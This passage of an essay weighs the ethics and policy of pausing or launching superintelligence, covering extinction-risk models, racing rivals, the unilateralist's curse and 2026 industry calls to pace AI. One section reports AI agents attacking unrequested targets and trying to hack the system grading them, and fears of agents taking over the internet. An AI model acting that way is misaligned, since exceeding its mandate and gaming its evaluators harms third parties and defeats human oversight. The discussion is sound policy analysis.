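Bostrom does consider that people care about their relatives. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and young people an earlier one for their parents' sake, so he expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. This discussion covers only people who are already alive. The model also allows only two outcomes, success and extinction. Some readers objected that a small group might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever, which could be worse for its victims than death.

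Others asked what would have happened if an earlier generation had reasoned this way. Suppose people in 1900 had been offered very long lives at a 90 per cent risk of extinction. On Bostrom's figures, they should have accepted, and probably none of the people born since would have existed. On a strict person-affecting view, the only thing to regret would be the deaths of the people alive in 1900. Many critics think this is reason enough to reject the view as a basis for public decisions.

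Bostrom answered that, all things considered, he would not endorse the view. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, or one party in a moral parliament, and that it helps to study the parts of a complicated ethics one at a time. He added that governments care little about people in distant millennia, or even about foreigners alive today, so a view that counts every living person is broader than the one they use. His critics replied that governments do plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people than present ones does not mean being indifferent to extinction.

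The parliamentary defence is reasonable, but it leaves the 97 per cent figure with much less practical force. In the authority's parliament, the person-affecting party has 45 of the 100 seats, and its best deal is to wait. The party would do worse still under MEC. The two views plausibly share a unit, and 1,400 years each for everyone now alive comes to about 10^13 years of life, while the future that *Astronomical Waste* describes contains perhaps 10^32. Even a very small credence in the impersonal view would then decide the outcome, for better or worse. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that some mixed moral views would also put safety first.

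### Growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) imagines a planner who decides how many years to run an AI technology. Each year it runs, the economy grows by 10 per cent, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the technology kills everyone. When the planner switches it off, both the growth and the danger stop.

Jones values a year of an average American's life at about six times what that person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year raises consumption by 10 per cent, a gain of 0.1 years' consumption. It also carries a 1 per cent chance of losing life worth six years' consumption, an expected loss of 0.06. The gain is larger, so the planner should start running the AI. But as people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption, and the planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

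How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, the quantity that the discount-rate formula called η.

| η | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

Economists consider all three values of η plausible, and across them the tolerable risk ranges from one in three to one in forty. If the yearly danger were above about 1.7 per cent, the planner should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of η. Greater wealth alone is therefore a poor reason to risk everyone's lives, at least for people as rich as Americans.

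When Jones assumes that AI also reduces ordinary deaths, the tolerable risk rises a great deal, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding safety research during a pause and economic growth that does not depend on AI. Corrected code from August 2025 shows that some pause is best in certain cases.

Jones and Bostrom together suggest that the argument for accepting large risks depends almost entirely on medicine. If so, other ways of extending life would weaken it. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that ageing-related decline will drop by 90 per cent within five years, without superintelligence. It might then make sense to launch in 50 years, because fewer people would die during that wait than during a ten-year wait now. Some readers thought the paper should have made this possibility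 central instead of presenting it as a variation near the end. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer delay acceptable, but noted that it had been slow so far.

### Could a pause become permanent?

All these calculations assume that a pause ends when it should. In November 2026 wolajacy argued that a pause would probably last longer than it should, because the break in investment would cause an "AI winter", a long period in which funders lose interest. wolajacy concluded that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

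But chips would keep improving, and wolajacy accepts that better chips drive progress in the long run. The argument therefore better supports predicting a delay of decades than a permanent stop. The difference is small for people now alive but enormous on the impersonal view, because a century's delay would lose almost none of the future's value, while a permanent stop could lose nearly all of it.

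Bostrom describes two other ways in which a pause could drag on. In the first, people postpone the launch each time the date arrives, because the danger is immediate and the benefits still seem far off. They are like a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always prefers to do it in a minute. The second can happen without any weakness of will, because if the people in charge are always middle-aged and healthy, each new group may have good reasons of its own to wait a few more decades.

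How much the chance of a permanent pause matters depends on the initial risk. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Launching now gives an expected 700 years of life, and the best wait gives about 910. If the pause becomes permanent, people get their ordinary 40 years. Pausing is still better unless the chance that it becomes permanent is above about 24 per cent. But if the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a fifth each year, the best wait is three years and gains much less, so a 4 per cent chance that the pause becomes permanent is enough to make launching now better.

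There is no good way to estimate the chance that a pause on AI would become permanent. The recombinant DNA pause ended after seven months and the American pause on pathogen research after three years, though a ban followed later. Many countries banned human reproductive cloning after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and those bans have lasted. But far more people want the cures for cancer and dementia that AI might bring than want to be cloned, which supports Katja Grace's view that people would return to AI. Grace also thinks it odd to take a great risk today merely because later generations might choose differently.

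The form of a pause also affects how long it lasts. If a leading company pauses to do extra safety work, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it grows out of a movement that regards the technology as shameful. Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else. The ten-year halt on chips for training that Nautilus describes would at least start with a planned end, and people could keep using existing models for medical research during it. An expiry date would make endless postponement less likely, because officials would have to act to extend the ban rather than to lift it, but it would not guarantee that investors came back.

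## Does restraint do any good if others go ahead?

So far the authority has had no competitors. Suppose a rival state could build the same technology and would probably take less care over it. Many people would then tell the authority to go ahead, because otherwise someone worse will. Strauss made this argument about the hydrogen bomb, and people in AI companies make it now.

The argument combines a prediction that others will build the technology whatever the authority does, a comparison that says the result would be worse if a rival built it first, and the moral claim that nobody does wrong by building something others would have built anyway.

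### Will a rival go ahead, and how bad would that be?

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, puts illustrative numbers on the prediction and the comparison. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. Applied to the authority, and assuming that it would win any race it joined, his figures give these chances of human extinction:

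| | Rival rushes | Rival goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Authority rushes | 50% | 50% |
| Authority goes slowly | 60% | 10% |

Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, hunters who work together can catch a stag, but a hunter who expects the others to wander off should chase a hare instead. Each side's best choice in such a race would likewise depend on what it expects of the other. Rushing would be slightly safer if the rival rushes, but going slowly would be much safer if the rival goes slowly.

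On these figures, an authority that cared only about extinction should rush only if it thought the rival more than 80 per cent likely to rush. But it may also care who ends up in charge. Suppose it values a world that it leads at 100 points, a world that the rival leads at 50, a world that both reach slowly at 75, and extinction at 0. Rushing has an expected value of 50 points. Going slowly has an expected value of 67.5 if the rival also goes slowly and 20 if the rival rushes, so the authority should rush if the chance of the rival rushing is above about 37 per cent. If it thinks a world led by the rival would be no better than extinction, and values a world that both reach slowly at 50, it should rush whatever the rival does. The case for rushing therefore depends heavily on how bad a world led by the rival would be, which is partly a moral judgement.

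The prediction that rivals are bound to race can also be self-fulfilling. A state that announces it gives its rivals a reason to race, much as the first American hydrogen bomb test spurred the Soviet programme. Carlsmith concedes, however, that some leaders may not believe in the danger at all and would rush even if everyone else held back.

People nearly always judge their own organisation to be more careful than its competitors, but if five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong.

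### "It makes no difference"

A hired killer can't excuse himself by saying that the client would have hired someone else. Yet similar reasoning seems respectable when a scientist or a government uses it. Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples, which resembles Williams's case of George, is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons and says that someone else would do it if he didn't.

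Glover thought results mattered too much to dismiss out of hand the argument that restraint does no good if others go ahead. But people who use this argument tend to forget side effects, such as encouraging others by taking part. Glover was also wary of the opposite principle, from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that a lie may enter the world but not through me. Someone who always follows it may refuse to take part even when refusing leaves other people worse off.

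Another of Glover's examples concerns people whose individual contributions seem too small to matter. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each has clearly harmed someone. If each takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any one bandit did, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm. By the same reasoning, an engineer who does a thousandth of the work on a dangerous system cannot escape blame merely because the share is small.

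Replaceability is a harder problem, because the harm would have been just as great if the person who did it had refrained. Derek Parfit discussed a case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, yet it is absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit's answer was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. No single bomber crew made much difference to the destruction of Dresden in 1945, but Kutz held each airman accountable for what they did together because each had intentionally taken part.

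These replies refute the claim that a replaceable builder bears no responsibility, but they are less useful for deciding whether to build. If the authority really could cut the risk of extinction from 60 to 50 per cent by joining the race, refusing would leave everyone in more danger, including the people it meant to protect. A strict believer in constraints might still refuse to impose a 50 per cent risk personally. Anyone else has to re-examine the prediction and the comparison, and an authority that relies on them to justify building should stop if either turns out to be false.

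### The unilateralist's curse

Other people's unwillingness to build a technology can be a reason not to build it, just as the argument from replaceability treats their willingness as a reason to build. One actor can launch a technology alone, but preventing the launch requires everyone who could launch it to hold back. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too many launches even when everyone means well.

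Suppose that a certain step is dangerous, that five laboratories could take it, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^5 ≈ 0.41.

With twenty laboratories, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 88 per cent. In effect, the most optimistic laboratory decides for all of them. Auctions have the same structure. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, notes that the winner may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less.

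*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, gives a historical example. In the 1850s many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin did so in 1859, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. The rabbits' descendants devastated large areas of farmland.

The proposed remedy, a principle of conformity, is for people in this position to become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. They can start by sharing their evidence. If they still disagree, or cannot talk, each can ask how likely the step is to be safe if nobody else thinks it is. Suppose that safe and dangerous steps are equally common and that each laboratory independently judges either kind correctly nine times in ten. A laboratory that judges a step safe should be 90 per cent confident of that on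 its own evidence, but only 50 per cent confident if one other laboratory disagrees, and about 0.1 per cent if four do.

Few people reason like this in practice, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deferring to the group, or to a law or institution that represents it, while remaining free to disagree ("comply in action, defy in thought"). If the five laboratories agreed to go ahead only when a majority favoured it, the chance of taking the dangerous step would fall from 41 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

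Those figures assume that the laboratories err independently. If they all relied on the same flawed test, they would tend to be wrong together. The chance of a launch would then be closer to 10 per cent, but a vote would do little to reduce it. The model also assumes that nobody gains privately from going ahead, which is plainly untrue of companies.

Deference can also block good acts. Suppose that a step is beneficial but that a common prejudice leaves each of five laboratories only 40 per cent likely to recognise this. If each decides for itself, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 92 per cent, compared with 32 per cent under majority rule. An employee who reports a danger that the rest of the company wants to hide, for example, is right not to defer. Bostrom and colleagues concede in their 2016 paper that history does not clearly favour the principle, because dissenters have often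 brought about what people later recognised as progress, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* stresses this concession. They can reply that societies usually suppress dissenters too much and that the curse may have corrected for this, though that is less reassuring when nobody can undo the step.

The curse can also work in reverse when one party can block a joint effort. If a treaty needs every country's signature, a single mistaken refusal is enough to block it. A government that is the only one to reject a slowdown should ask why the others want one, just as a laboratory that is the only one to favour a launch should ask why the others don't.

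### Renouncing biological weapons

A norm of deference restrains only those who accept it. The United States took the risk that others would go ahead when President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He limited American research to defensive work, such as vaccines, and ordered the stockpile destroyed. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

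Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and could cause global epidemics. There were also practical reasons to give them up. Germs act slowly and can infect the attacker's own troops, so they were of doubtful use in battle, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The biologist Matthew Meselson had argued to officials that America was pioneering a cheap weapon that poorer enemies could then copy. Protests over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam also gave Nixon a political motive.

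In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It had no inspection system. Soviet leaders then secretly enlarged their programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth about the programme only in 1992.

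Critics of unilateral restraint see this as proof that a ruthless rival will exploit it. Carlsmith draws the narrower conclusion that a vast programme can be hidden under an agreement that lacks effective verification, and worries that secret research on AI algorithms would be just as hard to detect. The Soviets did not trust the Americans either. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying. The historian Raymond Garthoff has argued that the FBI helped create this suspicion by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret American programme.

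Defenders answer that the United States lost almost nothing. Its own germ weapons would not have protected Americans from Soviet ones. Giving them up removed the risk of an American accident like the one at Sverdlovsk and helped establish a norm that nearly every country now accepts, at least officially. Nobody can show how many states would have built such weapons otherwise.

The defenders have the stronger argument about 1969. The prediction that someone worse would build the weapons was correct, but it was not a good reason for America to keep building them, because having them did nothing to stop the Soviet programme. Restraint may require a greater sacrifice with AI. Nixon gave up a weapon that his advisers thought nearly useless, whereas governments expect advanced AI to bring wealth and military power to whoever leads.

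### The calls to pace AI

In June 2026 Anthropic called for an option to slow AI development. It said the world needed a system for deciding collectively when to slow down, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. In July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI firms petitioned the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI.

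On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for a slowdown now. He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which might advance faster than anyone could control. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

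Amodei thinks that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
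2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Amodei did not want China to overtake the United States during a slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backed restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against model theft.

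Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to control the pace of frontier development, and promised to let in evaluators too. He said in an interview that a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade was unacceptable. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but wanted to work through the details.

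In April, *An easy coordination problem* (Grace, 2026) asked why these same four men, who all warn of the danger, could not simply agree to slow down. Their replies in September give part of the answer. They endorsed a direction but accepted no common limit. American antitrust law may forbid competitors to agree on one, and Amodei feared that China might promise restraint and then defect.

Some restraint followed. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits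 and board oversight at the end of September.

Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese side dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The US and Chinese governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but does not slow AI development.

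On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits to stop AI systems from improving themselves out of control. Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that Amodei himself recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and used the time partly to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

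Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 instead of stopping. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from disaster. Delaying each generation by 14 days would then add only 12 weeks.

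### Can the companies be trusted?

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and it sold them in November. Some people read his essay as marketing, since warning that a product is terribly powerful also advertises its power. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic and stopping open-source AI (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). If leading companies agreed to slow down together, they could keep their lead while new rules kept smaller rivals out.

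A warning can serve the speaker's interests and still be true, so it is more useful to ask what the company gives up and whether anyone else can check its claims. The delay to its next model hurts Anthropic if its competitors carry on. Outside evaluators could do more to settle the question, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given them all the access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

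Amodei's deeper justification for building AI is a subtle version of the argument that someone worse will build it otherwise. He argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy Anthropic's responsible practices because those practices attract recruits. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore runs two races at once and pulls others into both. Nobody has a reliable way to compare a world with Anthropic in the race to one without it, which is the comparison that matters. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders would have more reason to rely on that promise if the company specified what evidence would change its mind.

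### Building the brakes

Carlsmith's main argument is that many people who doubt the world should stop AI development now might still want it to be able to stop. Making each generation of AI safe takes time, and if there is too little, a society that cannot slow down will suffer a disaster. He therefore wants governments to "build the brakes" before they know whether they will need them. An authority could accept this even if it thought the risk was low.

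A company or country can slow down or stop on its own in two ways. If it is ahead, it can use its lead to work on safety until a competitor catches up, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It can also drop out, perhaps because it will not risk destroying humanity even if someone else will. The others then keep racing, though a company that drops out can still do safety research and share the results.

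Collective restraint could last longer. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about rules within a country, because a regulator can demand evidence of safety from every company, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building any. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests that starting with domestic rules may be best. Restraint between countries is harder because governments can watch the factories that make advanced chips and the data centres that use them, but can't easily watch people devising better algorithms. Carlsmith cites one estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

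Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably hold AI back for at least a few years, but perhaps not for decades. A pause might slow the search for better algorithms, since researchers need computing power for their experiments, but AI systems might speed up that search.

Restarting development safely would be difficult too. An international body would have to inspect a country's most advanced system before approving the next one, and some of its inspectors might pass the secrets to a rival. One solution is for countries to share everything, though the leading country would strongly object. Another is to put all advanced AI into a single international project.

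Carlsmith worries most that a body strong enough to stop everyone else's AI projects might also control the most powerful AI, and so face no effective opposition. The danger would be even greater if one country used AI to gain military supremacy and then imposed restraint on the rest. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. These safeguards would help, but an institution that nobody can resist may be able to ignore the expiry date. Unrestrained development could also concentrate power in whichever company or government won the race, so the danger is more a reason to design restraint carefully than to reject it.

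Carlsmith also warns that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states if they regulate their own companies while those states press on, or if they give up secrets during inspections. He thinks some AI safety advocates have been too quick to dismiss the risk of a permanent AI-powered dictatorship on the grounds that extinction would be worse. *America First*, an essay from August 2026, starts from the claim that only the United States can currently produce a frontier model, and considers whether it could control the pace of AI development alone. If its lead is that large, the country can give up some of it for safety. But the lead shrinks while the country waits, so it would need to decide beforehand how small a lead it would accept.

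## Whose moral judgement should an institution act on, and how should it deliberate?

A country deciding how small a lead to accept has to make moral judgements as well as forecasts. A person torn between moral views can ask herself how plausible she finds each one. The authority making the decision has no single set of beliefs to consult, because its officials disagree and the public it acts for disagrees even more.

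Barrett and Schmidt describe three ways to apply moral uncertainty to a government. The first is to argue to a single person that her own credences commit her to a certain policy, then repeat the argument for people with other credences. The second is to ask which credences it would be rational to have. These might vary widely, but would exclude great confidence in a deeply racist view. The third is to treat the government or society as having credences of its own, which represent the beliefs of its members. Barrett and Schmidt do not choose among these approaches.

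Addressing people one at a time may persuade voters, but it gives the authority no answer when people with different credences reach different conclusions. Asking what is rational requires less precise credences than it seems to. With the authority's original scores, MEC favours waiting unless the credence in the person-affecting view is above about 73 per cent, assuming the rest is split equally between the impersonal and rights-based views. Officials who put their credence in the person-affecting view at 20, 45 and 70 per cent could therefore all agree to wait. But an official who puts it at 80 per cent would launch, and it is hard to show that this is irrational.

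If the authority combines people's beliefs instead, the result can depend on whose beliefs it includes. Suppose that nine of its ten commissioners are certain of the person-affecting view and one is certain of the rights-based view. If the authority averages their credences, launching scores 80 points, waiting 63 and never launching 5. If it averages the credences of a public evenly divided between the same two views, the scores are 0, 35 and 25, so waiting comes first. Yet nobody in this public thinks waiting is best. Waiting may be a fair compromise, but the usual argument for hedging, that people who are unsure should allow for being wrong, does not apply here because everyone is certain of their view.

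### A majority for each reason but not for the result

Yes-or-no votes create another problem. Suppose three commissioners agree that a launch is permissible only if the risk is small and the people exposed to it consent.

| | The risk is small | Those exposed consent | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commissioner B | Yes | No | No |
| Commissioner C | No | Yes | No |
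| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each premise passes by two votes to one, but only Commissioner A accepts both, so the proposal to launch fails by two votes to one. Legal scholars first studied this pattern in courts with several judges. Philosophers call it the discursive dilemma.

If the commission votes only on whether to launch, it refuses, but it has no reason for refusing that most of its members share. If it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, it launches and can give reasons for doing so, but two of its three members think the launch is wrong. Van de Poel's demand that decision-makers give moral reasons seems to favour voting on the premises. But a commission should be reluctant to take an irreversible step that most of its members oppose.

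The commission could instead publish separate opinions, as courts do. Commissioner B would explain that the people exposed have not consented, and Commissioner C that the risk is too large. Each would have a good reason, but in the next case a developer could point out that a majority has already found both that the risk is small and that people consent.

In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that any voting rule meeting three conditions will sometimes produce judgements that are incomplete or contradict one another. The conditions are that the rule accepts any consistent set of opinions, treats all members alike, and decides every proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone.

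A large commission can avoid the conflict in the table by requiring a larger majority for each premise. If it adopts each of two premises only when more than three-quarters of the members accept it, fewer than a quarter reject either one. Fewer than half therefore reject at least one, so a majority accepts both. The threshold rises with the number of premises, reaching 95 per cent for ten. This makes launching harder, which is easier to defend when a mistake would be permanent.

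The difficulty remains if commissioners report credences instead of votes. Suppose one commissioner is 90 per cent confident that the risk is small and 10 per cent confident that people consent, while another has these figures reversed. If the two questions are independent, each commissioner is only 9 per cent confident that both conditions hold. But if the commission first averages their credences on each question, it gets 50 per cent for each and 25 per cent for both. Its confidence therefore depends on whether it averages before or after combining the two questions.

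### Justifying power to the people under it

One response to this disagreement is to stop looking for a single set of credences and require public justification instead. Under this principle, the use of power must be justifiable to every reasonable person subject to it. A government that followed the principle strictly would not enforce a law that some reasonable people reject.

Barrett and Schmidt argue that moral doubt gives governments several reasons to respect the principle. If reasonable people think a law is unjust, there is a fair chance they are right. Some moral theories also hold that it is disrespectful to impose a law on people who cannot accept it, and no plausible theory counts public justification as bad in itself. Similarly, many theories hold that coercion needs special justification, but none holds that failing to coerce does.

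These reasons are stronger if the principle is easy to satisfy. Suppose two people both think having no law would be disastrous, but each thinks the other's favourite law would be disastrous too. Both find a third law tolerable. The government could enforce nothing if a law had to be everyone's first choice, but it could enforce the third law if everyone only had to consider it better than no law. MEC would probably also select the third law for someone evenly split between the two people's views.

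But even a low bar can block a law that would prevent a catastrophe. Barrett and Schmidt's main example is a tax on meat that would greatly reduce animal suffering. Some reasonable people reject the tax because they think animals do not matter morally. Yet people kill more than 100 billion farmed animals a year, so even a 5 per cent chance that factory farming is wrong makes it disastrous in expectation. The bar can block laws that protect future people or foreigners in the same way.

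Defenders of the principle could try to rescue it by counting people as reasonable only if they are unsure and take account of the stakes. Barrett and Schmidt reject this because few people reason that way, so the "public" would shrink to a small minority, mostly academic philosophers. They prefer to treat public justification as a weighty rule that high stakes can override. The rule has more weight when more people object to a law, and when they object more strongly.

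The exception covers almost exactly the decisions the authority faces, because people disagree about whether foreigners and future generations count at all, and the number of people at stake is enormous. So the principle is least binding on the decisions for which officials want guidance most. An official who wants to override it can also nearly always claim that the stakes are high.

Whether the exception favours acting or refraining depends on who has the technology. If a company is about to launch, stopping it requires a law, so the presumption against coercion favours leaving the company alone. The exception then lets the state enforce a ban to prevent a disaster, even though some reasonable people reject the ban. Barrett and Schmidt mainly discuss coercive laws, but they say that much of their argument extends to other state action. If the authority itself is about to launch, the principle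 gives it a reason to hold back, assuming that exposing people to an inescapable risk is a use of power over them. The exception would then support the case for launching made by people who think the deaths from delay are the disaster.

Both sides can therefore appeal to high stakes. However, a mistaken launch is irreversible, unlike a mistaken ban, which a legislature can repeal. That is a reason to make the exception easier to use for a ban, though repeal will not help the patients who died while the ban was in force.

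### Deliberating without a formula

Van de Poel thinks the trouble starts earlier, when decision-makers assume that exactly one moral theory is right and represent all their doubt as credences in theories. Different theories may instead draw attention to different reasons that are all relevant. Officials may also be unsure how to describe the problem, such as whether a launch counts as imposing a risk on people or as failing to protect them from one.

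An authority's moral doubt about what it owes to people can also be a reason to find out more before it decides, to take extra precautions, or to look for an option it can adjust later. A formula that takes a fixed list of options and adds moral doubt at the end would leave out these possibilities.

His alternative is to seek coherence among principles, judgements about particular cases, the facts and the remaining doubt. The philosopher John Rawls called this coherence reflective equilibrium. Suppose the authority accepts the principle that nobody may impose a deadly risk on people without their consent. That principle would forbid driving, which the authority is confident is permissible. It might adopt Hansson's test of a fair system of shared risks instead, and then ask whether that test permits the launch. The authority can publicly explain its reasons for each revision.

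Van de Poel suggests that one way to do this is hypothetical retrospection, another of Hansson's ideas. The authority imagines looking back from several possible futures and asks whether it could still defend its decision. Van de Poel adds that the authority should judge each future by every credible moral view and avoid any future that would be unacceptable on even one of them.

In the authority's case, this rules out too much. A launch that ended in disaster would be unacceptable on every view the authority takes seriously, and even a successful one would be unacceptable on the rights-based view, because people did not consent to the risk. Waiting might also be unacceptable to someone who gives patients' complaints great weight, because hundreds of millions of people could die of curable diseases during a review that turns out to be worthless. Van de Poel acknowledges that there may be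 no acceptable future, or more than one. If there is none and a choice is unavoidable, he suggests looking for the least unacceptable future, and accepts that decision theory might help with this. But that brings back much of the problem of comparing theories.

Coherence also does little to ensure that a judgement is right. Officials can reach an equilibrium by revising whichever principle conflicts with what they want, and two careful commissions can reach different equilibria. Van de Poel does not claim to offer a complete alternative. His approach is more useful for finding better options and exposing bad reasons than for choosing between the options that remain. Who takes part also matters, because people who would point out an inconvenient case may be absent.

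### A say for everyone affected

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Counting their interests is not enough, because an analyst can count the losses of a farmer in Bangladesh without asking the farmer anything.

Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle of including everyone affected by a decision is hard to limit. Who is affected depends on the decision, which nobody knows until it has been made. To be safe, one would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for most subjects means nearly everyone on Earth. This conclusion is quite natural for a launch that could kill everybody, though it seems excessive for a local bus route.

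Barrett and Schmidt give several reasons to listen more to insiders than to outsiders, including that insiders know local conditions better and have to obey the law in question. These reasons have little force for a launch, because someone in Kenya would be no safer from it than someone living next to the laboratory.

No institution can hold a fair worldwide vote, since many governments do not let their citizens speak or vote freely. A random sample of the world's population is more feasible. Only about 40 of every 1,000 people chosen would be American, so the group might see the question differently from a committee in Washington. An American government would probably refuse to be bound by the group's judgement, but could at least be required to answer the group's objections.

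Future people cannot take part, so someone has to speak for them. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies and make recommendations but cannot block decisions. Israel's parliament created a similar office in 2001 and gave it the right to ask for time to study a bill. Parliament let the office lapse after one term, partly because members thought it interfered too much. Giving such an office more power would make it harder to ignore, but its power would also be harder to justify because the people it represents can never vote it out. The representative would also have to take a position on whether people who are never born have any claims, which is one of the moral questions at issue.

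Citizens' assemblies bring together a small group of ordinary people to hear evidence and make recommendations. In 1987 a Danish panel of this kind considered genetic engineering, and parliament then left work on animals out of a national biotechnology programme. In 2003 the British government held *GM Nation?*, a wide debate on genetically modified crops. Most of the roughly 37,000 people who returned questionnaires were hostile. Because these people had chosen to take part, the organisers also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue. As the recruits learned more, they accepted some possible benefits but became more worried about the risks.

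In 2022, by contrast, 17 of the 21 members of a British citizens' jury voted to ask the government to consider allowing the editing of human embryos to prevent serious genetic conditions. All the jurors had personal experience of such conditions. Public deliberation therefore doesn't always lead to restraint, and organisers can influence the outcome by choosing whom to invite. Patients and healthy people might well give the authority different answers if consulted separately, so it should have both groups deliberate together.

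### Two warnings from inside

People who work on a technology are often the first to see its dangers, but they rarely decide what happens to it. In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a report urging the government not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan still refused to surrender, they wrote, the government might consider using it with the approval of other nations and the American public.

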